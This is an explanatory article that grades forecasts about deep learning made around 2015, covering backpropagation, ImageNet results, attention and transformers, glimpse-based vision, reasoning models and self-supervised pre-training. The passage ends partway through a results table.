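# How accurate were forecasts about deep learning made around 2015?

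## Deep learning in 2015, and how to grade a forecast about it

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A training procedure uses data to set the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of millions of them. Between 2012 and 2015, deep learning went from a method few researchers used to the standard one in image and speech recognition, and it began to compete in machine translation. People, including some of its inventors and critics, then published forecasts of what it would do next, and a 2016 survey collected forecasts from a large group of researchers. The forecasts covered language, vision, games, medicine and general ability, as well as which training methods would last and how much progress would come from making networks larger. Events up to late 2026 settle many of these claims.

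### Networks, layers and learned representations

A neural network is a calculation built from many small, similar units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The usual choice in 2015 was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Units that work side by side form a layer, and each layer's outputs feed the next. Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. In *Deep learning*, a review in the journal *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three pioneers of the method, wrote that recent image networks had 10 to 20 layers.

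Before deep learning, engineers designed the features a classifier used by hand. The 2010 winner of ImageNet, an annual contest in naming the objects in photographs, used hand-designed descriptions of small image patches with a comparatively simple classifier on top (Russakovsky and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). A deep network instead learns its features from raw data. In LeCun and colleagues' example, the first layer of an image network typically learns to detect edges, the second particular arrangements of edges, and the third combinations that match parts of familiar objects. These learned features are the network's representation of the image, and learning them is called representation learning.

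The same review illustrates why this is hard. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white dog, may differ in almost every pixel if the pose and background differ, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may differ in very few. A classifier that works directly on pixels will therefore tend to group the wrong pictures together. A useful representation has to keep the small differences between dog and wolf and discard the large ones that come from pose and lighting.

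### Backpropagation, with two weights

Training starts from weights that give poor answers and improves them little by little. This requires a measure of error, E. It also requires the derivative ∂E/∂w for every weight w, which is how fast E would rise or fall if that weight rose slightly. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all the derivatives in one sweep from the output back to the input. Under the chain rule, if y changes at some rate as x changes, and z changes at another rate as y changes, then z changes with x at the product of the two rates.

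A network with two weights is enough to show it. The network has one input x, one hidden unit h (a ReLU) and one output y. The first weight, w₁, connects x to h, and the second, w₂, connects h to y. The only training example has input x = 2 and a right answer, or target, of t = 3. The weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit h | max(0, w₁x) = max(0, 0.5 × 2) | 1 |
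| Output y | w₂h = 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Error E | ½(y − t)² = ½(1 − 3)² | 2 |
| ∂E/∂y | y − t | −2 |
| ∂E/∂w₂ | ∂E/∂y × h = −2 × 1 | −2 |
| ∂E/∂h | ∂E/∂y × w₂ = −2 × 1 | −2 |
| ∂E/∂w₁ | ∂E/∂h × 1 × x = −2 × 1 × 2 | −4 |

The first three rows show the forward pass and the other four show the backward pass. The factor 1 in the last row is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for any positive sum. Both weights have negative derivatives, so raising either lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, each weight moves by a tenth of its derivative in the opposite direction, so w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and w₂ from 1 to 1.2. With the new weights, h is 1.8, the output is 2.16, and the error drops from 2 to about 0.35.

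Raising w₁ from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the output to 1.02 and lowers the error by 0.04, to about 1.96, which confirms the derivative calculated for w₁. Finding every derivative this way would take a separate run of the network for each weight. Backpropagation avoids that because each layer reuses the derivative from the layer above, as the row for ∂E/∂h reuses ∂E/∂y. In practice, programmers use stochastic gradient descent, which averages the derivatives over a small batch of examples, updates the weights and moves on to the next batch.

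For years most of the field expected this procedure to fail on deep networks. Researchers worried that it would get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although much better settings exist. LeCun and colleagues wrote that this is rarely a problem in large networks. In *Springtime for AI*, published in Scientific American in June 2016, Bengio called it a myth that had been dispelled only in the past year. The forecasters of 2015 had therefore just seen one confident negative judgement about neural networks proved wrong, which may have affected how they received the next ones. Whether researchers would one day have to replace backpropagation is a separate dispute.

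### Labels, rewards and network designs

The example above uses supervised learning, in which people label each training example and the network learns to reproduce the labels. If training goes well, the network can also label examples that were not in the training data.

Unsupervised learning uses no labels, and in 2015 the term covered many methods. One family had revived the field around 2006. In the first phase, called pre-training, researchers trained a first layer to reconstruct its own input, then a second layer to reconstruct the activity of the first, and so on upwards. In the second phase, called fine-tuning, they added an output layer and adjusted the whole stack with a limited supply of labels. By 2015 pre-training had lost much of its importance because ReLUs made deep networks easy to train directly, and LeCun and colleagues judged that only small data sets still needed it.

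Today's language models also begin with pre-training, but the procedure is different from building up a stack of layers one at a time. *Deep Learning for AI*, the 2021 Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes the newer kind, in which a network learns to predict missing words in a text. This is usually called self-supervised learning, because the data themselves supply the target. It uses no human labels, so it still falls under unsupervised learning in the broad sense used in 2015.

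Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, such as the score in a game, without telling it which action was right. Two network designs dominated in 2015, whatever the training signal. A convolutional neural network (ConvNet), the standard for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, assuming that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. It then merges neighbouring results, so that small shifts make little difference. A recurrent neural network (RNN), the standard for text, reads a sequence one element at a time and carries forward a list of numbers that summarises what has come before. Training an RNN involves multiplying derivatives back through every step, and over many steps the product tends to vanish (shrink towards zero) or explode (grow very large). The long short-term memory (LSTM), an RNN with special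 cells that can hold a value for a long time, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

### What the systems could do

Image recognition had the clearest record. The main ImageNet task gave each team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which the right label was not among the system's five guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues list the winners up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the later ones.

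| Year | Winner | Type of system | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | ConvNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | ConvNet | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | ConvNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | ConvNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | ConvNet | 2.25% |

The 2012 result changed minds, and within a year the vast majority of teams had switched to ConvNets. A team from the University of Toronto had entered a ConvNet with 60 million weights. Its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used the older methods. LeCun and colleagues wrote that ConvNets had almost halved the error of the best competing approaches, which is slightly generous. The reduction was 37%, or 42% for the Toronto team's other entry, which had extra training pictures and an error of 15.3%.

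Finding every object in a scene, however, was harder than naming one object per picture. The best entry of 2014 reached an average precision of 44% on the harder task, up from 23% the year before (missed objects and false alarms both lower this score). Even on the easier task, accuracy varied widely by category. Taking the best entry for each of the 1,000 categories, Russakovsky and colleagues found perfect scores on 121, but accuracy as low as 59% among the hardest, which included hooks and water bottles.

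Deep learning had improved speech recognition earlier. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2009 two graduate students, using graphics chips, got a pre-trained deep network to slightly beat the best existing systems on a small standard test. Nearly the same network beat the best systems for large vocabularies in 2010, and by 2012 Google had a production version in voice search on Android phones.

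Deep learning was at a much earlier stage in translation. The standard measure is BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine's translation and human ones from 0 to 100. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used one LSTM to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and a second to produce French from that list. They scored 34.8, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system, the older kind that translates short runs of words by statistics. Using their network only to choose among the phrase-based system's candidate translations raised the score to 36.5, which they described as close to the previous best, so the network on its own was still behind the leading systems. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the first real improvement over a state-of-the-art phrase-based system was 0.5 BLEU, and that systematic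 comparisons with large production systems had been lacking. A forecaster in 2015 who expected neural translation to take over was therefore extrapolating from a small lead.

Other results were demonstrations more than contests. Researchers joined a ConvNet to an RNN to produce image captions such as "A woman is throwing a frisbee in a park". DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, combined deep learning with reinforcement learning in a system that learned to play many Atari video games well. The system needed a new network for each game, as Mallah (2015) pointed out in *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015*, his survey for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Other groups had begun to generate new images, and Mallah found the public examples "quite low-res".

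In Scientific American, Bengio described how companies responded to the results by investing billions of dollars in the field and hiring away, by some counts, most of the professors who specialised in it. This matters when reading the forecasts, because many forecasters had careers, companies or reputations that depended on how the field fared.

### Direction, mechanism and date

A forecast about a technology usually makes several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. The cases below therefore get up to three separate grades, for direction (what would or would not improve), mechanism (the method that would bring it about) and date. Each can be right, partly right, wrong or too vague to grade. "Partly right" means that one part of a claim was true and another false. "Too vague" means that no plausible outcome would have contradicted the wording. It also covers anything the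 forecast left out, so a forecaster who gave no date gets no credit for timing, even if the rest of the forecast was right. Outside the 2016 survey, forecasters seldom gave probabilities, which rules out numerical measures such as the Brier score.

Suppose, for example, that a researcher had written in January 2015: "By the end of 2017, computers will name ImageNet pictures more accurately than a trained person, because networks will first learn from huge collections of unlabelled photographs."

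The direction is right. Russakovsky and colleagues had measured a trained person's top-5 error at 5.1%. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network at 4.94% in February 2015, and that year's contest winner reached 3.57%.

The forecast was wrong about the mechanism, because the networks that passed the threshold learned from the contest's labelled pictures. Predicting that neural networks would do it isn't enough for a grade of "partly right", because almost every team already used them by January 2015.

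The date is right, with almost three years to spare, because the researcher wrote "by". Had the forecast said "in about three years", the date would have been wrong because it was too cautious. People who quote old forecasts often restate a deadline as an expected date, or the reverse.

The phrase "a trained person" is also imprecise. The 5.1% came from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second annotator, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% wrong on a smaller set. If an image counts as correct when either annotator got it right, the error falls to 2.4% on the 204 images they shared. Judging by the winners' table, machines overtook people in 2013 if the human error rate is 12.0%, in early 2015 if it is 5.1%, and in 2017 if it is 2.4%. The comparison is rough, since the images differed and the 204 shared ones seem to have been easier than average, but the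 choice of human error rate can clearly move the date by years. It is therefore fairest to grade a forecast by the measure of human performance that the forecaster named or, if none was named, the one in common use at the time.

The breadth of a forecast matters as well. If the researcher had written that computers would "see better than people", the ImageNet result would not have been enough to call the forecast right. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that its result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

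### What looking back does to the record

People remember striking forecasts and forget unremarkable ones, such as correct predictions of steady progress or predictions of modest advances that never came. Suppose 200 researchers each publish one bold prediction, and each prediction has a one in twenty chance of coming true. About ten will come true. If later writers quote only those ten, the researchers will seem able to predict the future, even though none of them had any special knowledge. People also remember spectacular failures. Bengio's article opens with one from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who said in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

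People also misremember details, usually in favour of the famous event. *Introduction to Computer Vision* calls ResNet the first system to beat the human error rate. That is true among the contest winners in its table, but the network with a 4.94% error rate had done so earlier the same year.

The other danger is that vague forecasts are easy to read as correct. Mallah closed his survey with seven things he expected to see in 2016. One was an AI "finally dominating the game of Go", which anyone could check, and by June 2016 Bengio could cite a network's victory over the top-ranked player Lee Se-dol. Another was "some impressive dialogue systems". Mallah did not say what would count as impressive, so this forecast is too vague to grade on direction. A reader in 2026 is likely to mark it correct anyway because chatbots later succeeded, but that success came after the year he was forecasting.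 The remedy is to quote the forecaster's words with their date, decide what would have counted as failure, and only then look at what happened.

Both dangers affect the nine cases that follow, because the cases were not chosen at random. Each draws on published statements from about 2014 to 2017, made by identifiable people or a defined group of respondents, and includes at least one claim that can be compared with later events. I chose them to include optimists and critics, claims about methods and about abilities, and forecasts that came true, were too bold or were too timid. Well-known texts are over-represented because people kept and quoted them. A count of hits among the nine would therefore be a poor estimate of how well the average researcher in 2015 predicted what followed. The 2016 survey comes closest to providing a good one, because its organisers put set questions to a whole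 group and reported the dull answers along with the striking ones.

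## The outlook in the 2015 Nature review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton

LeCun and colleagues ended their review with four short paragraphs on the future of deep learning. In one, they predicted a larger role for unsupervised learning, which is covered in a separate section below. The other three were about language, vision and reasoning, and in each they named the method they expected to bring progress. Their predictions about methods are therefore easy to grade, but the timing is harder because the only timeframe they gave was "the next few years", in the paragraph on language.

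### Text: attending to one part at a time

LeCun and colleagues expected RNNs that read sentences or whole documents to become much better once they learned "strategies for selectively attending to one part at a time". Selective attention addressed a known weakness. The list of numbers that passed between the two LSTMs of Sutskever and colleagues had a fixed length, so a long sentence had to fit into the same space as a short one.

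*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio, had already described a remedy, a translator that could go back to individual words of the English sentence as it wrote each French word. It translated significantly better than the basic design. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton were therefore extrapolating from a result that Bengio had helped obtain the year before, which made their forecast well informed but less bold.

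The mechanism is called attention. In its present form, the network uses trained weights to compute three vectors (lists of numbers) for every word. The query stands for the kind of information that would help to interpret the word, the key for the kind of information the word can supply to others, and the value for that information itself. To update one word with query q, the network takes three steps:

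1. It scores every word j by how well that word's key matches the query: sⱼ = q · kⱼ. The dot means that it multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the products.
2. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ). This conversion is called softmax.
3. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights: output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ.

For all the words at once, the formula is Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing too large when the vectors are long. The example below leaves this division out.

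Take the headline "River bank floods". The word "bank" could refer to a riverside or to a business. Suppose its query is (1, 2), and suppose that the first number in each value stands for water and the second for money. (The numbers in a real network rarely have such tidy meanings.)

| Word | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |
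| floods | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.09 | (3, 0) |

The output is about (3.4, 0.5). On its own, "bank" was evenly split between water and money, but after one round of attention it is mostly about water.

A slight change in any key, query or value changes this output only slightly, so backpropagation can train the whole procedure. This smoothness depends on the network attending to every part at once, to different degrees, so the forecast that it would attend to one part at a time was not literally accurate.

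Until 2017 researchers used attention as an addition to an RNN. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and removed the RNN. Their design, the transformer, stacks many layers in which every word attends to every other word, as in the example. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different queries, keys and values, so that a word can draw on its neighbours in several ways. Since the formula takes no account of word order, the transformer also receives a vector that encodes each word's position. It scored 28.4 BLEU in translation from English to German, over 2 points above the best earlier results, including those from combinations of several models. (The figures for English to French in the previous section are on a different test and cannot be compared with this one.)

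The new design was also much faster to train, which probably mattered more in the long run than the 2 points. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, explains why. An RNN needs its summary of the first word before it can compute its summary of the second, and so on, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many processors are available. A transformer has to compare a million pairs of words, but it can compare them all at the same time. The drawback is that doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) credited the transformer's efficiency with making it possible to train models with over 100 billion weights. By then transformers were the usual choice for language.

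The forecast was right about the direction and timing of progress, because the transformer appeared two years after the review and had taken over the field within five. It was partly right about the mechanism, since attention did produce the improvement, but in models that no longer used RNNs. On a more generous reading, the review claimed only that RNNs would get better with attention, which they did, though the 2014 translation system had already shown this.

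### Vision: deciding where to look

LeCun and colleagues expected much of the future progress in machine vision to come from systems that were trained as a whole and combined ConvNets with RNNs "that use reinforcement learning to decide where to look". People also take in a scene by moving their gaze around it, because the human eye sees sharply only in a small central area called the fovea.

Researchers at DeepMind had built systems of this kind in 2014. The one that Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) described in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* works as follows:

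1. It takes a "glimpse" at one point in the picture. A glimpse consists of several square patches centred on that point, each twice as wide as the one before, all shrunk to the same size. The centre is therefore sharp and the surroundings are blurred.
2. A small network turns the glimpse and its location into a list of features, and an RNN adds these to its summary of the earlier glimpses.
3. From this summary the system computes where to look next, with some randomness, and takes another glimpse.
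4. After a fixed number of glimpses it names the object. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Backpropagation cannot train the third step by itself, because picking a location at random is a jump with no derivative. This is where reinforcement learning comes in. Mnih and colleagues used a rule from 1992 called REINFORCE, which changes each weight w in proportion to

(R − b) × ∂ log p / ∂w

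Here p is the probability the system gave to the location it picked, R is the reward it then received, and b is a baseline, roughly the reward it usually gets. If the system normally names 70% of pictures correctly, b is 0.7. A success then counts as +0.3 and a failure as −0.7, so the system becomes more likely to pick locations that led to a success and less likely to pick those that led to a failure.

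The main attraction of glimpses was that each one takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the picture, whereas a ConvNet's computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels. For pictures 100 pixels square, each glimpse reduced 10,000 pixels to four patches of 12 by 12, or 576 numbers. Mnih and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits placed at random in a picture containing fragments of other digits. With eight glimpses the system got 10.8% wrong, against 16.5% for a ConvNet with about as many weights. However, this ConvNet had a single convolutional layer, far fewer than the ConvNets that were winning ImageNet, and Mnih and colleagues left large-scale object recognition for future work.

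Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014) moved on to real photographs in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*. They put convolutional layers inside the glimpse network, the combination the review describes, and trained it to read house numbers from Google Street View. On tightly cropped pictures, their best version had an error of 3.9%, against 3.96% for the best ConvNet. That result required averaging over many sampled paths of glimpses, and a single model without averaging had an error of 5.1%. The advantage was clearer on larger, loosely cropped pictures, where their error was 4.46% against 5.60% for the ConvNet.

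The review summarized this kind of evidence as showing that such systems "already outperform passive vision systems at classification tasks". That was true of classifying digits, but neither paper tested the approach on anything like the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

### What won instead

The next big advance came about seven months after the review and made ConvNets deeper. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) began by showing that adding layers could make a network less accurate. An ordinary 34-layer network got 28.5% of its first guesses wrong on ImageNet, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. It also did worse on the pictures it had trained on, so memorisation was not the problem. In principle a deeper network should never do worse in training, because the extra layers could just copy their input, but the training procedure failed to find such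 a solution.

The remedy was to add a shortcut around every few layers, so that a block's output is F(x) + x, where x is its input and F is whatever the layers in the block compute. Suppose a block receives the number 5 and the ideal output is 5.2. An ordinary block has to learn to produce 5.2, but a block with a shortcut only has to learn the difference, 0.2. If the block should leave its input unchanged, F only has to be zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, compared with 27.9% for its 18-layer counterpart. Kaiming He and colleagues went on to train networks of 152 layers, whereas the review had described 10 to 20 as typical of recent designs. A combination of six residual networks of different depths won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

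Residual networks also helped find several objects in one scene, a task that had seemed well suited to glimpses. When He and colleagues replaced the ConvNet inside an existing detection system with a residual one, average precision on a standard test rose from 21.2% to 27.2%. The networks processed the whole picture and learned from labels, without an RNN or reinforcement learning.

The next design change came from language processing. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut each picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. Using patches greatly reduces the computation that attention requires. A picture 224 pixels square has about 50,000 pixels, and comparing each one with every other would take about 2.5 billion comparisons. Divided into patches, the same picture has only 196 units to compare, which takes about 38,000 comparisons.

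The table compares two of these vision transformers with the best ConvNets of the time. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet pictures for which the system's first guess was right, a stricter measure than top-5. The best single residual network of 2015 reached 80.6% on this measure. Computation is measured in core-days on Google's TPUv3 chips.

| System | Design | Accuracy | Computation for pre-training |
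|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-L | Residual ConvNet | 87.54% | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student | ConvNet | 88.5% | 12,300 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 87.76% | 680 |
| ViT-H/14 | Transformer | 88.55% | 2,500 |

The larger transformer and the best ConvNet were almost equally accurate, but the transformer needed only about a fifth of the computation. It also needed a great deal of data. Both transformers in the table were first trained on about 300 million labelled pictures that Google had collected. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet alone, their accuracy was a few percentage points below that of residual networks of similar size. A ConvNet has useful assumptions about pictures built in, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together, but a transformer needs enough examples to learn most of them.

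LeCun, Bengio and Hinton forecast systems that would look at a picture in a sequence of glimpses, chosen by an RNN that learned from rewards. The vision transformer only partly fits this forecast. It gives more weight to some parts of a picture than to others, but it processes every patch and learns how to weight them by ordinary backpropagation.

Researchers continued to use the idea on a smaller scale. *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (2017) proposed an improved version, but still cited results on digits as the approach's main successes. *NEURO-DRAM* (2019) applied it to three-dimensional brain scans. These scans are large, and it may help a doctor to see which regions the system examined.

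Two things probably held glimpses back. First, the computation they were meant to save became less of a problem. The review reports that the time needed to train a large ConvNet had fallen from weeks to a few hours within two years. Second, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in their 2021 lecture, a reward carries only a few bits of information, so a system that learns from rewards alone needs a very large number of attempts. A system that processes the whole picture has no locations to choose and can learn everything from labels.

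The review correctly predicted progress in machine vision, which improved a great deal, but it was wrong about the mechanism. Two parts of its description, ConvNets and training the system as a whole, held up for years, but both were already standard in 2015, so they don't count as successful forecasts. The review gave no date for the progress in vision, so the timing is too vague to grade.

### How the authors saw it in 2021

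LeCun, Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award and used their published lecture to update the review. In discussing text, they described attention as "a transformative addition to the neural net toolbox" and gave the transformer the central place that RNNs had held in 2015. They also accepted a broader reason for attention's success than the one in their forecast. Attention lets a network select its inputs as it runs, so it can work with sets and graphs as well as sentences.

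On vision, the lecture does not mention glimpses. It names residual networks as the most popular family of ConvNets and describes putting transformers on top of ConvNets, to help find objects in a scene, as a very promising trend. It omits the vision transformer, which uses no ConvNet and had been public for nine months when the lecture appeared in July 2021. In revising their outlook, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton still expected ConvNets to remain the base of vision systems.

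The biggest change was that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote more about reasoning. They gave it two sentences in 2015, but in 2021 they listed it as one of deep learning's three main weaknesses, along with needing too many examples and performing poorly in unfamiliar conditions. They used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between system 1 tasks, such as recognising a face, which feel effortless, and system 2 tasks, which require a deliberate sequence of steps. They wrote that deep learning was good at system 1 tasks, but that its use for system 2 tasks was "still in its infancy" and larger networks would not be enough to fix this.

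They suggested several ways forward without choosing among them. One was to give networks "fast weights", a second set of weights that change and fade quickly. These could act as a short-term memory, letting a network set a calculation aside, work out part of it separately and then come back. Another was to let quick, intuitive judgements guide a slower search, as in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The lecture does not propose having a network write out its reasoning in words.

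### Reasoning: vectors in place of rules

In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton predicted that major progress in AI would "ultimately" come from systems that combine representation learning with complex reasoning. They said this would require new methods that replaced the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors.

They were referring to a long-standing approach to AI in which a programmer writes down facts and rules of inference. Given "Socrates is a man" and "all men are mortal", a program of this kind derives "Socrates is mortal". A symbol like "man" has no content in the program and can only be the same as another symbol or different from it, whereas vectors can also be similar. A network trained on news stories gives "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" nearly the same vector, so much of what it learns about one day also applies to the other.

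The best examples of reasoning with vectors in 2015 were small. One was the neural Turing machine, an RNN with a separate memory it could read and write, which learned to sort a list. Another was the memory network, which read a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings* and correctly answered questions such as "where is Frodo now?"

The reasoning systems that later succeeded are language models that write out their steps before they answer. If asked when a train arrives that leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours and 35 minutes, such a model might write that two hours after 9:40 is 11:40, and that 35 minutes after that is 12:15. Each word it writes becomes part of its input for the next one. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation per word. Once the model has written down 11:40, it can start the next step from that result.

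Laboratories train these models with reinforcement learning, using basically the same rule that Mnih and colleagues used for glimpses, except that the model now chooses words instead of locations. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a mathematics problem and four reach the right answer. The average reward is 0.4, which serves as the baseline. Each word in the four successful attempts counts as +0.6 and becomes more likely, and each word in the six failures counts as −0.4 and becomes less likely. The method suits mathematics and programming well because it requires a way to check the answer but no worked solution.

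This had to wait for pre-trained models because the rule only works on a model that already succeeds now and then. If all ten attempts fail, the average reward is 0, every attempt counts as 0, and the model learns nothing. Pre-training on large amounts of text produced models that succeed often enough to learn. Bengio and colleagues complained in 2021 that reinforcement learning takes far too many trials, but it takes far fewer when it starts from a capable model.

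OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had needed a formal language and rule-based software to reach a silver-medal score, so in this contest learned reasoning did replace some of the rule-based methods. By 2026 the leading AI companies all offered reasoning models.

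It is open to argument whether this is what LeCun, Bengio and Hinton meant. The case in favour is that programmers don't give these models rules of inference, and everything the models do between reading one word and writing the next is an operation on large vectors. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also never expected words to disappear. In their 2021 lecture they distinguish the symbols people use to communicate from the vectors a network turns them into, and a reasoning model fits that description. Its written steps also do the same job as the separate memories they admired in the 2015 review.

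However, the intermediate results in written reasoning are symbols. When a model writes "11:40", it reduces a rich vector to a few characters and then builds on those characters, one discrete step after another. This is closer to the older view of reasoning than to the review's suggestion that everyday reasoning consists of "many simultaneous analogies". In 2021, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton hoped for networks that could reason step by step while working with vectors throughout, but written reasoning works with vectors only between one word and the next.

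The forecast was therefore partly right about the mechanism. Learned operations on vectors did replace hand-written rules, but the reasoning uses written symbols in a way that neither text anticipated. The forecast was right about the direction, partly because it included the word "ultimately". Language models improved enormously before 2024 with little special training in reasoning, so a claim that major progress had to wait for reasoning would have been wrong. The word "ultimately" also makes the forecast's timing too vague to grade.

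## Learning without labels

In 2015 nearly every system that won a contest had learned from labelled examples. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton nevertheless wrote in their *Nature* review that they expected unsupervised learning to become "far more important in the longer term". They argued that people and animals learn mostly by observing the world, without being told the name of every object.

The cost of labelling was another reason to hope that machines could learn without labels. Doersch, Gupta and Efros pointed out in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) that the internet held hundreds of billions of pictures, far more than anyone could pay to have labelled. They also admitted that, after decades of effort, unsupervised methods had yet to extract useful information from large collections of full-sized photographs. One earlier system had needed a million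 hours of processor time to discover just three kinds of object.

A year after the review, Bengio wrote in Scientific American that the best results still required close human involvement and that most algorithms relied on labels people had made. The review's forecast therefore went against the trend of the previous few years, so it was bolder than the same authors' forecast about attention.

### A bet over ice cream

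On 23 September 2014, Alexei Efros, who works on computer vision at the University of California, Berkeley, bet his colleague Jitendra Malik that a narrower version of the idea would come true by the first day of autumn 2015. In *“The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!” (almost) 10 Years Later*, Efros (2023) writes that Malik would buy him a gelato if, by then, some method could match or beat a system called R-CNN at finding objects in the photographs of Pascal VOC, a standard test with 20 categories. The method could learn from Pascal VOC's own labels, but it could not use any extra human annotations, such as ImageNet labels, for pre-training.

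Malik was one of R-CNN's inventors. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, describe how it works:

1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels, and a ConvNet turns it into a list of 4,096 numbers.
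3. For each category, a simple classifier uses these numbers to score the region. Where two high-scoring regions overlap heavily, R-CNN keeps the better one.

Pascal VOC had too few labelled pictures to train a large ConvNet. Girshick and colleagues wrote that the conventional solution was unsupervised pre-training, but they instead pre-trained the ConvNet on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Then they replaced its output layer with one for the 20 Pascal categories plus "background", and fine-tuned the network on image regions from Pascal VOC.

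In this second phase, a region counted as an example of a cat only if its overlap with the true box around a cat was at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a region is the same size as the true box but shifted sideways by half its width, the two share half a box and together cover one and a half, so the overlap is a third and R-CNN would have learned to treat the region as background.

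R-CNN had an average precision of 54.2% on Pascal VOC 2007, compared with 33.7% for a leading system with hand-designed features. Adding a step that corrected the edges of the bounding boxes raised R-CNN's score to 58.5%.

This result surprised Efros because ImageNet's categories are so different from Pascal's. He wondered whether the labels had helped, or only the extra pictures. If only the pictures had helped, a method that ignored the labels should do about as well, and he would win his gelato bet.

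### Guessing where a patch belongs

Doersch, Gupta and Efros tried to find out by training a ConvNet on the ImageNet pictures with the labels thrown away. They invented a task for which the pictures themselves supply the answers:

1. Cut out a square patch, 96 pixels wide, from somewhere in a picture.
2. Cut out a second patch from one of the eight positions around it, such as directly above or to the lower right.
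3. Feed the patches to two copies of a ConvNet that share the same weights, and have a few further layers guess which of the eight positions the second patch came from.

Researchers use this task in the hope that the network has to learn about objects to get the answer right. If one patch shows a cat's eye and the other its ear, the ear probably belongs above the eye, but only a network that has learned something about cats can use this. The task is hard even for people, who do about as well as the trained network. The network was right 38.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

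The network also learned shortcuts. A line that runs from one patch into the next shows their relative positions, so Doersch and colleagues left a gap between patches and shifted each one slightly at random. Another shortcut came from camera lenses, which bend different colours by different amounts. In some photographs this makes the green part of the image slightly smaller than the rest, and the network learned to use the coloured fringes to locate a patch relative to the lens. The researchers fixed this by removing most of the colour information.

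*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) trained a network for four weeks on one graphics chip, then copied its weights into a detector like R-CNN and fine-tuned the detector on Pascal VOC. The table gives average precision on the 2007 edition of Pascal VOC, including later results from a revised version of the paper.

| Starting weights | First results | With rescaling | Larger network, with rescaling |
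|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 40.7% | 45.6% | 42.4% |
| Patch positions, no labels | 46.3% | 51.1% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet labels | 54.2% | 56.5% | 68.6% |

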